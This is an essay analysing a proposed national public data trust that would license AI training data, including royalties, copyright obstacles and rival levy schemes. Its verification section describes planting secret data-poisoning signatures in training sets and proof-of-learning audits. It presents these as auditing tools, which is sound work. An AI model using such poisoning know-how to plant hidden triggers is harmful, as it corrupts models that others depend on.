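# A Public Data Trust for AI Training Data

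## The argument for a public data trust

A public data trust is a proposed national body that would hold the data companies use to train AI models and license it to commercial developers on the public's behalf. Developers would pay a share of their revenue and accept conditions on how they release what they build. No government has built such a trust. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) set out the design in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, which was posted in March 2023 and appeared that August at AIES, an academic conference on AI, ethics and society. Chan and Bradley (2023) made the same case more briefly, with Britain in mind, in an article of the same title for the Bennett Institute for Public Policy at Cambridge.

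The trust would control access to two kinds of data used to build foundation models, which are general-purpose AI models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many uses. Pre-training data is the huge body of text, images or other material from which a model first learns, and most of it comes from the web. Human feedback data consists of written examples and rankings from people, which developers use to refine the model afterwards.

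Chan and colleagues say the web data comes from the digital commons, by which they mean humanity's collective intellectual and cultural contributions in digital form. These include Wikipedia, Reddit, news sites, scientific papers and the roughly 60,000 books on Project Gutenberg. This is a loose use of "commons". In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) follows the political economist Elinor Ostrom in reserving the word for a resource that a definite community governs by its own rules, as opposed to one that anybody may take from. Wikipedia fits that description, but the web as a whole mostly doesn't. The trust would therefore be setting up governance for something that never had it, which is a bigger undertaking than "reclaiming" suggests.

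### What trustees owe

A trust is an old legal arrangement in which a trustee holds and manages assets for the benefit of others. Delacroix and Lawrence worked out how it could apply to data in *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019), and Chan and colleagues take the idea from them. The form is attractive because the trustee's duty is strict. Trustees have a fiduciary duty of undivided loyalty to the beneficiaries, whereas an ordinary duty of care requires only reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Trustees may draw a fee, but they may not profit from the trust or let their own interests conflict with the beneficiaries'. If a beneficiary sues, the trustees have to show that they acted properly.

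But the data trusts that Delacroix and Lawrence had in mind are quite different from the national one. People would choose to pool their legal rights over their personal data, such as the right to have a company erase it. There would be many trusts, each with its own terms. One might favour medical research and another financial return, and members could switch between them.

Chan and colleagues keep the board and the fiduciary duty but drop most of the rest. They propose one trust, acting for the whole public, over material that is mostly not personal data. They would allow specialised trusts alongside it, for health data for instance, but nobody could move a share of the web's text to a rival, so the trustees would not be disciplined by the threat of people leaving. Undivided loyalty is also hard to define when the public's interests conflict. An illustrator wants a high royalty on image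 models, while a small business that buys cheap pictures wants a low one. Delacroix and Lawrence would let each of them pick a trust, whereas a national board would have to choose between their interests.

### The case in five steps

Chan and colleagues summarise their argument as five claims:

1. AI development depends heavily on the digital commons.
2. Private companies control that development, and the people who contribute to the commons have little say in it.
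3. AI deployment causes negative externalities, meaning costs that fall on people who are not party to the activity.
4. No existing alternative corrects the imbalance of power.
5. A trust that controlled access to the data would help to correct it.

The claim that AI development depends on data has solid support. Researchers had found scaling laws, which are regular relationships between a model's performance and its number of parameters, the amount of training data and the computing power used. Developers responded by collecting more data, and by 2023 text datasets contained trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and image datasets as many as four billion pictures. Chan and colleagues acknowledged at the time that data generated by models might reduce this dependence.

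*A Public Data Trust for AI Training Data* points to the cost of computing as evidence of private control, since it had given companies a near-monopoly on the largest models. Contributors can't easily push back. Developers often keep their datasets private and offer few ways to opt out, and one person withdrawing their handful of data points would make no noticeable difference to a model. A collective body is needed because withholding data only works if a great many people do it together.

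The harms fall into two groups, decay of the commons and unemployment. At March 2023 prices, OpenAI's programming interface for ChatGPT produced about 750,000 words for $2, cheap enough to flood forums with propaganda or plausible mistakes. The commons also decays more slowly as people lose the incentive to sustain it. Someone who asks a chatbot a programming question doesn't visit Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites, which then loses advertising income and perhaps the next answer as well. Unemployment can result even when the company pays for its data, since the programmers whom OpenAI hires as contractors to write training examples are helping to build a system that may replace them.

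Chan and colleagues forecast most of this in 2023. They describe mechanisms and give early signs, such as artists' complaints, but they don't measure lost traffic or lost work. The forecasts were reasonable, and their argument doesn't depend on all of them coming true, since a royalty would rise and fall with the use of the models.

*A Public Data Trust for AI Training Data* gives the least support to its claim that nothing else works. It asserts this in a sentence and cites Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth's survey of alternatives as the most closely related work. Yet a reader could accept its claims about dependence, private control and harms, and conclude that governments should tax AI companies and spend the money on artists, which doesn't require a data trust.

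The argument therefore depends on the last claim, that controlling access to data gives a public body power over developers. Chan and colleagues openly "assume that the trust has the necessary bargaining power" when they describe what it would negotiate for. Their reason is that training the most capable models would be severely hindered without the commons. That is probably true, but developers who may keep scraping the web don't need a trust that holds a copy of it. Chan and colleagues think an outright ban on scraping is infeasible, so the trust's power would have to come from regulation, inducements and technical checks on what developers train on. The rest of their case depends on those measures.

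### Royalties and where they would go

Chan and Bradley use the example of DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator at the time, which was trained on the work of artists, many of them living. In March 2023 users could buy 115 generations for $15, about 13 cents each, and all of that went to OpenAI. Under the proposal, a company that wanted to train such a model for commercial use would have to get its images from the trust, which would negotiate a share of the model's revenue for an artists' fund. They suggest that the fund could run like an arts council, giving grants to individuals and events, or like the existing schemes that collect royalties for authors. A royalty scheme tries to pay people according to how much their work is used, which for an image model would mean working out whose pictures contributed to what. An arts council avoids that problem by deciding whose work deserves support,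 but most of the artists whose work the developer used would receive nothing.

Chan and colleagues cite Canada's levy on blank recording media as a precedent. The levy compensates the music industry for private copying. The Copyright Board of Canada's decision for 2025 to 2027, *CPCC* (2025), kept the rate at 29 Canadian cents per blank CD. Authors receive 58.2% of the proceeds, performers 23.8% and the makers of recordings 18%. The levy shows that a public body can collect a small charge and share it out by formula. It also shows that revenue falls as people stop using the medium it applies to. Canadians bought about 1.44 million blank CDs in 2024, which would bring in about C$417,000 at 29 cents each, and the board accepted a forecast that sales will fall to about a million by 2027.

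A royalty on revenue would hold up better than a charge on one kind of disc. But while the Canadian levy is a precedent for the fund, it is hardly one for the bargaining, because a statute requires importers and manufacturers of CDs to pay.

Chan and Bradley draw their moral argument from Henry George, the nineteenth-century American who wanted a tax on land values to replace all other taxes. They quote his description of land value as "a value created by the community", and claim a share of the digital commons on the same ground. The comparison fits the web as a whole rather well, because no one contributor made it valuable as training data, but it fits individual works badly. In *The Single Tax What It Is and Why We Urge It*, George distinguished sharply between land, which nobody made, and the products of labour, which he held belong outright to their makers. His examples of a maker include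 the man who "paints a picture", so by his rule the community has no claim on the picture.

The digital commons also differs from land because it can shrink, and Chan and colleagues' main concern is that it will. George argued that a tax on houses means fewer houses, whereas if we tax land values "there will be no less land". Money raised from land can therefore be spent on anything without affecting the supply of land, but money raised from the commons has to reach the people who maintain it, or the commons will keep decaying.

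Not all of a developer's revenue is rent in George's sense, either. Some of it pays for engineers and machines, which he wanted to leave untaxed, and Chan and colleagues say only that part of the value is rent. The economists Zachary Gochenour and Bryan Caplan make a similar objection to George's tax on land, according to the economics reference site Econlib. They argue that discovering what lies under a piece of land is itself an improvement, so a heavy tax on mineral wealth would discourage exploration. A company that sifts usable text out of the raw web could object on the same grounds.

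### A 1% royalty, as an illustration

Chan and colleagues set no royalty rate, so the figures here are only an illustration. Citing the company's securities filing, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, for Fortune, that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A 1% royalty on all of that revenue would be $170 million, or about 50 cents for each of roughly 340 million US residents.

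Anthropic would have owed the royalty even though it made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter. Other things equal, paying it would have increased the loss to about $737 million. A levy on operating profit would have raised nothing. A charge on revenue raises money even while an industry is spending everything it earns on computing, which is the argument for it and also the reason developers would fight it.

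The $170 million would be trivial as a general dividend, since paying each resident $100 for the quarter would take $34 billion, twice the company's revenue. It would still make a substantial targeted fund, enough for 17,000 grants of $10,000. Other developers would pay too, and the revenue subject to the royalty can grow very fast. Anthropic's revenue a year earlier was $1.4 billion, so the same royalty would have raised $14 million. Even so, at any rate a developer could afford in 2026, the money would support a large arts council but would not come close to replacing wages.

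Chan and colleagues expect the fund to keep pace with the damage, because models earn more revenue as they take over more work from people. Based on their own example, I expect the link to be weaker.

When a 13-cent picture replaces a $200 commission, the illustrator loses $200, but the royalty applies only to the 13 cents. Competition widens this gap because it lowers the price of AI work without reducing the number of people that work displaces. Nolan notes that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters.

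Deciding who should receive Anthropic's money is also difficult. The choice is easy for an image generator, but not for a model that writes code, letters and legal summaries. Chan and colleagues accept that funds would become less narrowly targeted as models become more general. Chan and Bradley therefore describe a "Digital Commons Dividend" for the broader public as well as for the sectors that AI disrupts most. On the figures above, the more money moves from the sector fund to the dividend, the more fairly it is spread, but the less it can do to keep anyone working.

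### Conditions on the models

Money doesn't address a flood of poor content, so the trust would also put conditions in its licences. One condition is regular auditing, by the developer and by outsiders, to check that a model's output is of acceptable quality and that filters catch output that isn't. Chan and colleagues don't specify what quality is acceptable.

The other is structured access. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, uses the term for arrangements in which people use an AI system, normally through a cloud service, without receiving a copy of it. The developer can control who uses the system and for what purpose, and can stop users from altering or reproducing it to escape those controls. OpenAI released GPT-3 this way, through an interface open only to users it had approved. For the commons, the useful control is a cap on how many requests a user may send, which makes it harder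 to generate low-quality text in bulk.

Critics object that structured access concentrates power in the companies that run the interface. Shevlane replies that other bodies could make the access decisions, or that governments could regulate them. A data trust would be one such body, so the proposal goes beyond compensation. Unlike a tax, the trust would give the public a say in how companies release their models.

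Chan and colleagues also claim some side benefits. A trust that held the training data could keep test questions out of it, so that models could not score well by memorising the answers. It could help people get their personal data erased from every licensed model at once, though methods for removing the influence of single data points were still immature. And it could pay for data that makes models safer, such as human judgements of harmful answers, and publish it for free. Each company has a reason to leave that expense to its competitors, because safety benefits everyone whether or not they pay for it.

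### Who would control the trust

The trust would be national because it needs legal authority, for example to regulate commercial training or to make technology companies hand over their users' data. A country could probably require companies to hand over only its own citizens' data. Chan and colleagues would put the trust where AI companies cluster, in the United States or the United Kingdom. They want a board that represents a wide range of society and reports regularly to the legislature.

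Developers would have good reason to seek control of the trust, and could lobby the government, corrupt board members or buy off individual data holders. Chan and colleagues suggest guarding against this with disclosure of the board's funding sources, strict conflict-of-interest rules and regular review by independent civil-society organisations. They worry just as much that a government might press the trust to release private data for an intelligence agency's model, or to remove politically awkward facts from the training set. To help the trust resist such pressure, they would model its independence on that of a central bank and let it keep a portion of its royalties so that it need not rely on the ruling party for money.

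That last safeguard creates a conflict of interest that the paper doesn't discuss. A trust funded by a percentage of model revenue gains when companies sell more, but the caps and audits it is supposed to impose would often reduce their sales. This could bias the trustees' judgement even if they don't personally profit.

An earlier proposal handles the danger from the state differently. Huq (2021), in *The Public Trust in Data*, argued that American states and cities should place residents' personal data in public trust, under a common-law doctrine by which the state manages certain assets for everyone. Private companies would keep physical custody of the data so that officials could not use it for repression, and courts could enforce limits on both. Chan and colleagues' trust would hold the data itself, because it must be able to hand out or refuse copies. It would therefore have to rely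 on its independence, rather than on separate custody, to prevent misuse by the state.

They leave open how the board would get that independence, deferring the details of governance to "future implementation". Those details include who appoints the trustees, how long they serve, who may dismiss them, and how they should weigh an illustrator's livelihood against the public's access to cheap images.

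## How the trust would gather data and check its use

Chan and colleagues are much more specific about the data than about the board. They want the trust's collection to match or beat what a commercial developer could assemble alone, because a developer with better data of its own would have little reason to ask for a licence. The trust would gather data from the open web, platforms that restrict copying, the private records of large technology companies, and people paid to write and rank answers.

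### Where the data would come from

The trust would scrape the web continually, since the web keeps growing. It could start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and work with a group such as EleutherAI, the non-profit research collective to which Bradley belonged. Its staff would then look for errors, maliciously planted text, personal information and illicit content. They would store unsafe material separately where possible, because developers need examples of violent images, for instance, to filter them out. A diverse panel of experts would do or supervise this work, and the trust would record its reasons for every significant decision.

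*Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) shows how hard curation is on this scale with the case of LAION-5B. It was one of the most widely used image datasets until its hosts took it down, after people reported thousands of child sexual abuse images in it. A careful trust could spare developers that kind of trouble, but it would take on the risk itself.

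Some sites forbid scraping, and some users attach restrictive terms to their work. The trust would ask platforms like DeviantArt or Reddit's art forum to let users opt in. Artists might accept because a trust can bargain for payment, which a single artist can't do. Recruiting the first artists would be difficult because the trust's bargaining power depends on how many have joined, and the first thousand illustrators would give it almost none.

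Google, Meta and Twitter (now X) also hold user data that scrapers can't reach. The government could require these companies to show every user an option to transfer their data, and promote it with a public campaign, though Chan and colleagues expect that inertia might keep participation low. Alternatively, it could order the companies to hand over the data. Chan and colleagues respond to the objection that this is radical by arguing that many users probably never meaningfully consented to private control either, since terms of service are so long and difficult that many people skip them.

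That is a good argument against the companies' claim to the data, but it doesn't establish a claim for the trust. Someone who never agreed to let Google train on their email hasn't agreed to let a public board license it to Google's competitors either. An email also has at least two parties, one of whom may live abroad, so limiting the transfer to citizens' data would be complicated.

For human feedback data, the trust would work with crowdworkers' collectives and the platforms that hire them, so that each worker could choose to include their examples and rankings. A platform might refuse for fear of losing business to rivals, but requiring all platforms to take part would remove that worry. Workers employed by a data vendor may also have no data of their own to contribute, because under US law an employer owns the copyright in what employees write for the job unless the two sides sign an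 agreement that says otherwise.

### The missing power to license

Chan and colleagues require the trust to respect copyright when it scrapes. But they say that most web pages carry no licence, which makes them "all rights reserved" by default, and that a government could empower the trust to license these pages. This would make the trust much more attractive to developers, who can use only a small fraction of Common Crawl if they stick to openly licensed pages.

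Under existing copyright law, the trust can offer only the small fraction of data it can already share, plus whatever people opt in. To license the rest, it would need a new legal power.

In the United States, section 201(e) of the copyright statute, printed in GovInfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*, denies effect to any attempt by a government body to "seize, expropriate, transfer, or exercise rights of ownership" over an individual author's copyright, except in bankruptcy or where the author has already transferred it voluntarily. Section 202 separates ownership of a copy from ownership of the copyright, so the trust could hold a copy of a blog post and still be unable to give a developer permission to use it. The same applies to emails and photographs that companies hand over under a government order.

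Section 201(e) protects individual authors, so it doesn't cover works that a company owns from the start, such as a newspaper's staff reporting. But the trust would still need a legal basis for licensing those works without the company's agreement.

Congress could pass a law creating a compulsory licence. It has created such licences before, although the U.S. Copyright Office, in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), wants them only in exceptional cases. The trust could instead rely on an exception to copyright, such as fair use. But an exception wide enough to let the trust copy the web for commercial training would probably let developers copy it too, so they wouldn't need the trust's licence.

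Britain has no such power either. Its exception for computational analysis covers only non-commercial research, so a body that licenses data to AI companies is unlikely to qualify. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed a long consultation on changing the rules. But according to Fairhurst (2026), in *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*, ministers "essentially binned all of its options" and chose to watch litigation and other countries.

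A British statute also might not override US copyright. House legislators wrote in their report on the American law that section 201(e) would protect foreign authors against decrees that purport to take away their US copyright. A British trust's licence to use a British blogger's work might therefore not protect a developer that trains in the United States.

In a shorter workshop version of their paper, Chan and colleagues leave the legal framework to future work. This is a big omission because the licensing power is the one benefit a rich developer couldn't get by scraping more carefully.

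### Three checks

If a legislature granted the power and a developer signed a contract to train only on data from the trust, the trust would want to verify that the developer used the data, that it used nothing else, and that the model it sells is the one the trust examined.

To find out whether a developer used the data, the trust would plant secret signatures in it. Each signature pairs an input with an output that an ordinary model would be very unlikely to give. The trust alters a little of the data so that a model trained on it learns the pairing, and later tries the secret inputs on the finished model. The idea comes from data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data to control a model's behaviour. Earlier experiments had made an image model give a chosen caption by changing just 0.01% of its dataset. Chan and colleagues set four requirements for a signature:

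1. Finding it in the data should be computationally difficult.
2. A model should learn it even from a single pass through the data.
3. A model that never saw the altered data should be very unlikely to produce it.
4. It should not significantly harm the model's performance.

They didn't know whether any method met all four.

A signature can't show that the developer used no other data. To check this, the proposal uses proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021. The developer saves checkpoints during training. Each checkpoint records the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), which data produced them, and auxiliary information such as the state of the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights.

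The trust first runs a statistical test on the starting weights to confirm that they are random, since the model could otherwise have been trained on other data beforehand. It then picks some of the intervals between checkpoints, reruns the training across each one with the recorded data, and compares the resulting weights with those the developer saved. Hardware introduces small random differences, so the trust sets a tolerance and rejects the proof if the weights differ by more than that.

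Rerunning every interval would mean training the whole model again, so the trust has to sample. If it reruns 50 of 1,000 equal intervals at random, it uses about 5% of the original computing and has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of including at least one of 10 altered intervals. To raise the chance to 95%, it would have to rerun about 26% of the training. If the computing for the original run cost $100 million, checking that one model would cost $26 million instead of $5 million. Jia and colleagues suggested rerunning the intervals in which the weights changed most, but in 2023 no selection method had a formal guarantee of security.

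The last check is whether customers are using the model that the trust verified. If the developer rents its computers, the trust can send the cloud company a hash of the verified weights, a short fingerprint that changes when the weights do. The cloud company then refuses to run a model with any other fingerprint. If the developer owns its machines, the trust can send unusual secret inputs to the public service and to its own copy of the verified model, and compare the probabilities that each assigns to possible outputs. The trust needs a copy of the final weights to do this. If only the developer has them, Chan and colleagues concede that the trust can do little.

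They acknowledge other problems too. Someone has to decrypt the weights to rerun the training, so the trust would need to do this secretly in-house or hire verifiers legally bound to secrecy. The checks would be expensive, and the trust would have to repeat them because developers keep updating their models with users' ratings. Chan and colleagues also leave a reliable version of the signatures to future work. All three checks have weaknesses that a determined developer might exploit, so it makes sense to use them together.

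### What researchers have added since

Signatures now look much more practical. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) trained language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on text in which planted passages made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. The secret pairings never appeared in the text. Because the secret outputs were random tokens, a model that hadn't seen the planted passages would have about a 1 in 2,500 chance of ranking any given one among its top 20 guesses, which let the researchers calculate the risk of a false alarm. The chance of the largest model getting its result by luck was about 1 in 10⁵⁵. Its scores on standard benchmarks showed no significant drop.

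At this scale, that meets the requirements on false alarms and performance. Bouaziz and colleagues acknowledge that the planted passages are still too easy to detect. They also needed to know how the target model splits text into tokens, but a trust could require developers to disclose this as a condition of the licence.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) is the closest successor to proof-of-learning. Its software makes a compact fingerprint of the model and the data at every training update, chains these records so that nobody can edit them later without being detected, and replays a random 1% of the updates. It reliably detected added and omitted data at the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. An older statistical method had struggled to detect additions, which matter most to the trust.

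For a model of about 2 billion parameters, the largest tested, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. Most of the cost therefore moves from the trust to the developer. This would help a public body on a limited budget, but a developer would have a strong reason to object to a 19% slowdown on a $100 million run. Leading commercial models are far larger than 2 billion parameters, and the overhead may differ at that scale.

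Liu and Sharma's certificate keeps the training method private, but the verifier still needs the model's starting state and final weights. Zero-knowledge proofs could remove that need by letting a developer prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing private inputs such as the weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a review of these systems, reports that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. If that ratio held for a full training run, proving a month of training on the same hardware would take more than 80 years.

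Proving less would take less computation. With the method in *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a developer commits to a set of weights and proves, without revealing them, that they achieve a claimed score on text the auditor chooses. Xia and colleagues report that proving the main operations in one such audit of a 13-billion-parameter model took 131 seconds, and that the computation needed doesn't depend on how long the training lasted. A high score on the trust's data would suggest that the model had learned from it. It couldn't rule out the use of other data, so the secrecy problem remains unsolved for that check, where a solution is most needed.

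The outlook is better for privately hosted models. A developer can publish a cryptographic commitment to its weights and then prove that a particular answer came from those weights. Xia and colleagues cite a system that takes about 13 minutes to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. That is too slow for every customer's question, but the trust only needs spot checks, and 300 proofs would take one graphics processor less than three days. A vendor reports proving 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model. The trust would no longer need its own copy of the weights, but it would still have to confirm that the committed weights are those of the model whose training it had checked.

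Chips could eventually do some of this work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 feasibility study, describes secure processors that could record hashes of the training data. According to the study, versions able to withstand a determined adversary still need research, but existing commercial security features offer a near-term base. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about monitoring hardware in general. It also recommends whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, which need no new technology. Chan and colleagues don't mention either, but protecting whistleblowers would be cheap, and a company that secretly trained on other data would depend on its engineers' silence.

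### Reasons to join

All these checks work only if the developer has agreed to them. Chan and colleagues reject a general ban on scraping because they think it is infeasible and because researchers and archivists scrape the web too. They instead propose rules on commercial training, along with some incentives.

One incentive is a label, like Fair Trade, for companies that use only the trust's data. It would work if customers could easily recognise it, if some of them cared, and if those customers spent enough to cover the cost of complying. Chan and colleagues find all three conditions plausible, though they grant that the third "remains to be seen". The third is demanding because the cost includes the royalty, the checks and any limits on how the company may release its model.

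The trust could also save developers work by supplying cleaner, better documented data, and it might reduce their legal and social liability for harms that come from the data. Longpre and colleagues found that developers often bundle data without tracking its sources or licences, and argued in 2024 that no complete system for tracking them existed.

But these savings depend mostly on how much data a developer needs, while the royalty grows with its revenue. At the earlier illustrative rate of 1%, Anthropic would have owed $170 million for one quarter, money that could instead fund a lot of data cleaning. A start-up with little revenue would get the same dataset for almost nothing. Voluntary membership would therefore appeal most to small companies, although the trust exists to bargain with large ones. Only the reduction in liability clearly grows with the size of the developer, and its value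 depends on how courts treat training.

The trust also can't force large developers to join by withholding its data, since they can keep scraping. Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024) point out in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* that one party's use of data leaves just as much for others, that excluding people from it is often difficult, and that copying it costs almost nothing.

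This leaves required authorisation as the main source of bargaining power. Under this rule, a company would need the trust's permission to train a model for commercial use on data scraped from the internet. When a company released a model, the trust would check that it was authorised, and would investigate or go to court if it was not. Chan and colleagues think the threat of such a law might be enough to get companies to take part, but the threat only works if the legislature seems willing to pass the law.

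The rule would leave many developers alone. Chan and colleagues accept that the trust couldn't track every small team that scrapes some data and trains a model. This doesn't worry them because their concern is the power of large companies. They also give open-source developers lower priority. In their view, these developers will stay behind the leading companies for lack of money, computing power and talent, and serving a top model to millions of people costs far more than training it. A business that deploys a model commercially would still face the checks, even if a non-profit had trained it.

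Requiring authorisation would also make imperfect checks more useful. If joining is voluntary, a developer that finds the checks too intrusive can decline. A legal requirement could put the burden of proof on the developer, so that a company without an acceptable training record couldn't sell its model. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation works similarly, since inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation.

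## How the proposal was received, and the alternatives

In 2023 Chan and colleagues thought that the political will for a trust might already exist. ChatGPT had made AI a public issue, governments were drafting rules, and artists were suing Stability AI, which makes image generators, over its use of their work. Governments have since become much keener to make AI developers pay, but the schemes they are discussing mostly leave the data with whoever holds it now.

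Few researchers have built on the proposal. Chan and colleagues presented it as a poster at GenLaw, a workshop on generative AI and law at ICML 2023, one of the main machine learning conferences. Chan and Bradley also presented it to policy readers in a Bennett Institute article. As of April 2026, the proposal had 11 citations in Crossref, a registry that links scholarly publications. Crossref misses some citations, so the real number is probably higher.

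The paper for Public Domain 12M, a 2024 dataset of about 12 million captioned images, draws on the proposal. The dataset avoids the licensing problem by using pictures that copyright doesn't restrict.

The proposal has drawn few responses, so there is little direct criticism to report. The most important objections to the trust come from people who share its aims but prefer another remedy. Some want communities to govern datasets themselves, some want a law that makes developers pay, and others want owners to decide whether to sell.

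### Datasets that a community governs

*Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (Huang and Siddarth, 2023) presented an alternative in the same month as the trust proposal. Huang and Siddarth, then at the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research group, also worry that companies build models from the commons and then damage it. But their definition of the commons is broader, covering text and images as well as infrastructure such as internet cables, standards bodies and open-source software.

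They also point out that developers use people's judgement as well as their writing. OpenAI chose pages for WebText, a dataset behind its GPT models, partly by the scores Reddit users gave to posts. Someone who votes for a link owns no copyright in the page, so a royalty based on copyright would pay them nothing. This supports Huang and Siddarth's view that copyright licences and individual data rights are a poor fit for models trained on a commons.

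They propose several remedies. Developers would disclose in a standard format what is in their datasets and what their models can do. Consortia would fund organisations that monitor models, set standards and carry out audits. Either the law or a norm would require developers to give high-quality data back to the commons. People and communities who supply data for fine-tuning, the stage that adapts a model to a particular task, would have some form of shared ownership.

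Giving data back avoids the attribution problem of royalties, and the data also helps people who could never afford a licence. But it wouldn't pay creators such as illustrators. Someone would also have to judge the quality of the data companies gave, since otherwise a developer could meet its obligation with text generated by its own model.

Open Future, a European think tank, developed the idea in 2024 with six principles for datasets that people share and govern as a commons. It aimed to share data widely while stopping companies from extracting its value without giving anything back.

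Some groups have already built similar datasets. In 2025 researchers led by EleutherAI, which Chan and colleagues had suggested as a partner for the trust, released Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it, which performed about as well as the first two generations of Meta's Llama at the same size. This shows that open text can produce a usable model, though not necessarily a leading one, since those Llama models were already old by then.

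Common Pile, a collection of public domain and openly licensed text, poses a problem for the trust. Anyone can download it for free, and under existing copyright law, most of what the trust could license from the open web is the same kind of text.

The Mozilla Foundation's Mozilla Data Collective, which opened in 2025, gives contributors more control by letting communities and organisations share datasets on terms they choose. A group that has recorded speakers of a minority language could let teachers use the recordings and turn down a commercial developer. Unlike a national board, the people making that decision would know the recordings and the speakers.

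Supporters of a governed commons favor it mainly because contributors make the rules, researchers and small companies can get data without a large budget, and nobody has to wait for a new law.

Chan and colleagues think democratising AI requires both free use and letting the public decide together how companies develop and deploy it. In their view, unrestricted access to a system could prevent a society from limiting uses it considers harmful. They were writing about access to AI systems, but open datasets have a similar problem. EleutherAI can't take Common Pile back from a company that uses it and contributes nothing.

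### Laws that make developers pay

A government can make developers pay creators without holding any data itself, by letting every developer train on copyrighted work for a charge the government sets.

In December 2025 a committee at India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed a very broad version of this idea in a working paper. Developers would get a blanket licence to train on any copyrighted work they had accessed lawfully, and rightholders could not opt out. In return, developers would pay a share of their global revenue to a central collecting body, which would distribute the money to rightholders.

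The committee's case rests mainly on the cost of negotiating. A single licence and a single payment would help start-ups, which can't bargain with millions of owners, and owners, few of whom can bargain with OpenAI. An opt-out would mostly help owners who know about it and have the means to enforce it. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, dissented because it wanted an exception that would let developers train without paying.

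A charge on global revenue would be difficult for many countries to copy because the charges would add up. If ten countries each charged 1%, a developer would owe 10% of its global revenue. The total could never exceed 1% if each country charged that rate only on sales within its borders.

India's plan also leaves out much of the digital commons. Bot Populi's *who pays for the commons* objects that the money would go only to registered rightholders. Volunteers who correct Wikipedia and libraries that scan books would get nothing.

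The plan has stalled. By October 2026 the committee had fallen silent and still hadn't prepared the second working paper the government had promised by February, according to the Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). The Delhi High Court has also disagreed with the first working paper in a case about ChatGPT, as Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*.

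Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (November 2026) avoids both the global charge and the narrow list of recipients. It proposes that a company selling access to AI models in the EU pay a percentage of its revenue from those sales into a single fund if it trained the models on publicly available content. The charge would apply regardless of where the company was based or had trained the models. Because it is a charge on local sales, it avoids the conflict with American copyright that a British trust would face.

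Collecting societies would distribute most of the fund to creators and rightholders, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. Creators couldn't waive their claim, so publishers couldn't make them sign it away. A fixed share would go to stewards of public content, such as libraries, museums, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters. Research would be exempt. Releasing a model under an open-source licence would also be exempt until somebody supplied that model commercially.

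Open Future mainly argues that no licensing market, however good, can cover most of the content that developers train on. The deals that do happen are between the largest developers and the largest owners, which leaves out individual creators and small AI companies. *Beyond AI and copyright* (Keller, 2025), an earlier white paper, had already laid the groundwork for the plan. It focused on the health of the whole information ecosystem rather than individual claims of infringement, and warned about concentrated control over knowledge.

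Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the owner has reserved the right to do so. In exchange for the money, owners under Open Future's plan could no longer use this reservation to stop developers from training on public content. They could refuse only by putting their work behind a paywall or some other access control.

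A newspaper with subscribers can hide its work from developers fairly easily, but an illustrator who finds clients by showing pictures on the open web can't do so without hiding them from clients too. If many illustrators hid their work anyway, the digital commons would shrink, which both Open Future and Chan and colleagues want to prevent.

Some developers seem willing to pay. Open Future's plan follows a call by the French AI company Mistral, earlier in 2026, for a European content levy. Open Future also consulted Mistral and Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, although it takes sole responsibility for the plan. Their interest makes sense, because a levy would give them legal certainty and their American competitors would pay the same rate on European sales. The plan's summary omits the rate, and Open Future leaves the size of each share in the fund for later discussion.

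### Who gets the money, and who can say no

Other levy proposals differ from Open Future's on these points. Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the open licences of that name, asks for a levy in *Key Issues* (2026), its outline for the European Commission's copyright consultation. The levy would support a general fund for open information without creating a right to remuneration, so no individual owner could claim a share. This would help Wikipedia and similar projects the most and working illustrators the least.

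*Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output* (Cornelißen, 2026) relies on press reports to describe a German government proposal, which the government had not yet published. Companies would pay when their AI systems generate content in the EU, whether or not anyone could recognise a particular work in the result. Collecting societies would distribute the money, but only to copyright owners who let developers train on their work for free. Owners who objected would negotiate their own licences.

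Charging for output has two practical advantages. Creators wouldn't have to prove that a developer trained on their work, and EU law would apply even if the training took place in the United States. But a developer could pay twice, once through the levy and again to the owners who opted out. The German government warns that new rules could make AI models more expensive or less available in Europe.

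Cornelißen notes that collecting societies would also benefit, because they would administer a large new source of income and deduct their costs from it. People in those societies had promoted payment for output before the government did. This doesn't make such payment a bad idea, but the legislature would need to watch the deductions.

The British proposal closest to the public data trust is *Creative Sovereignty*, a policy brief from the University of Southampton. It combines a compulsory licence with a "creative sovereignty trust" that would negotiate, collect and distribute the fees. Developers would have to disclose their training data, and an independent auditor would check that they followed the rules.

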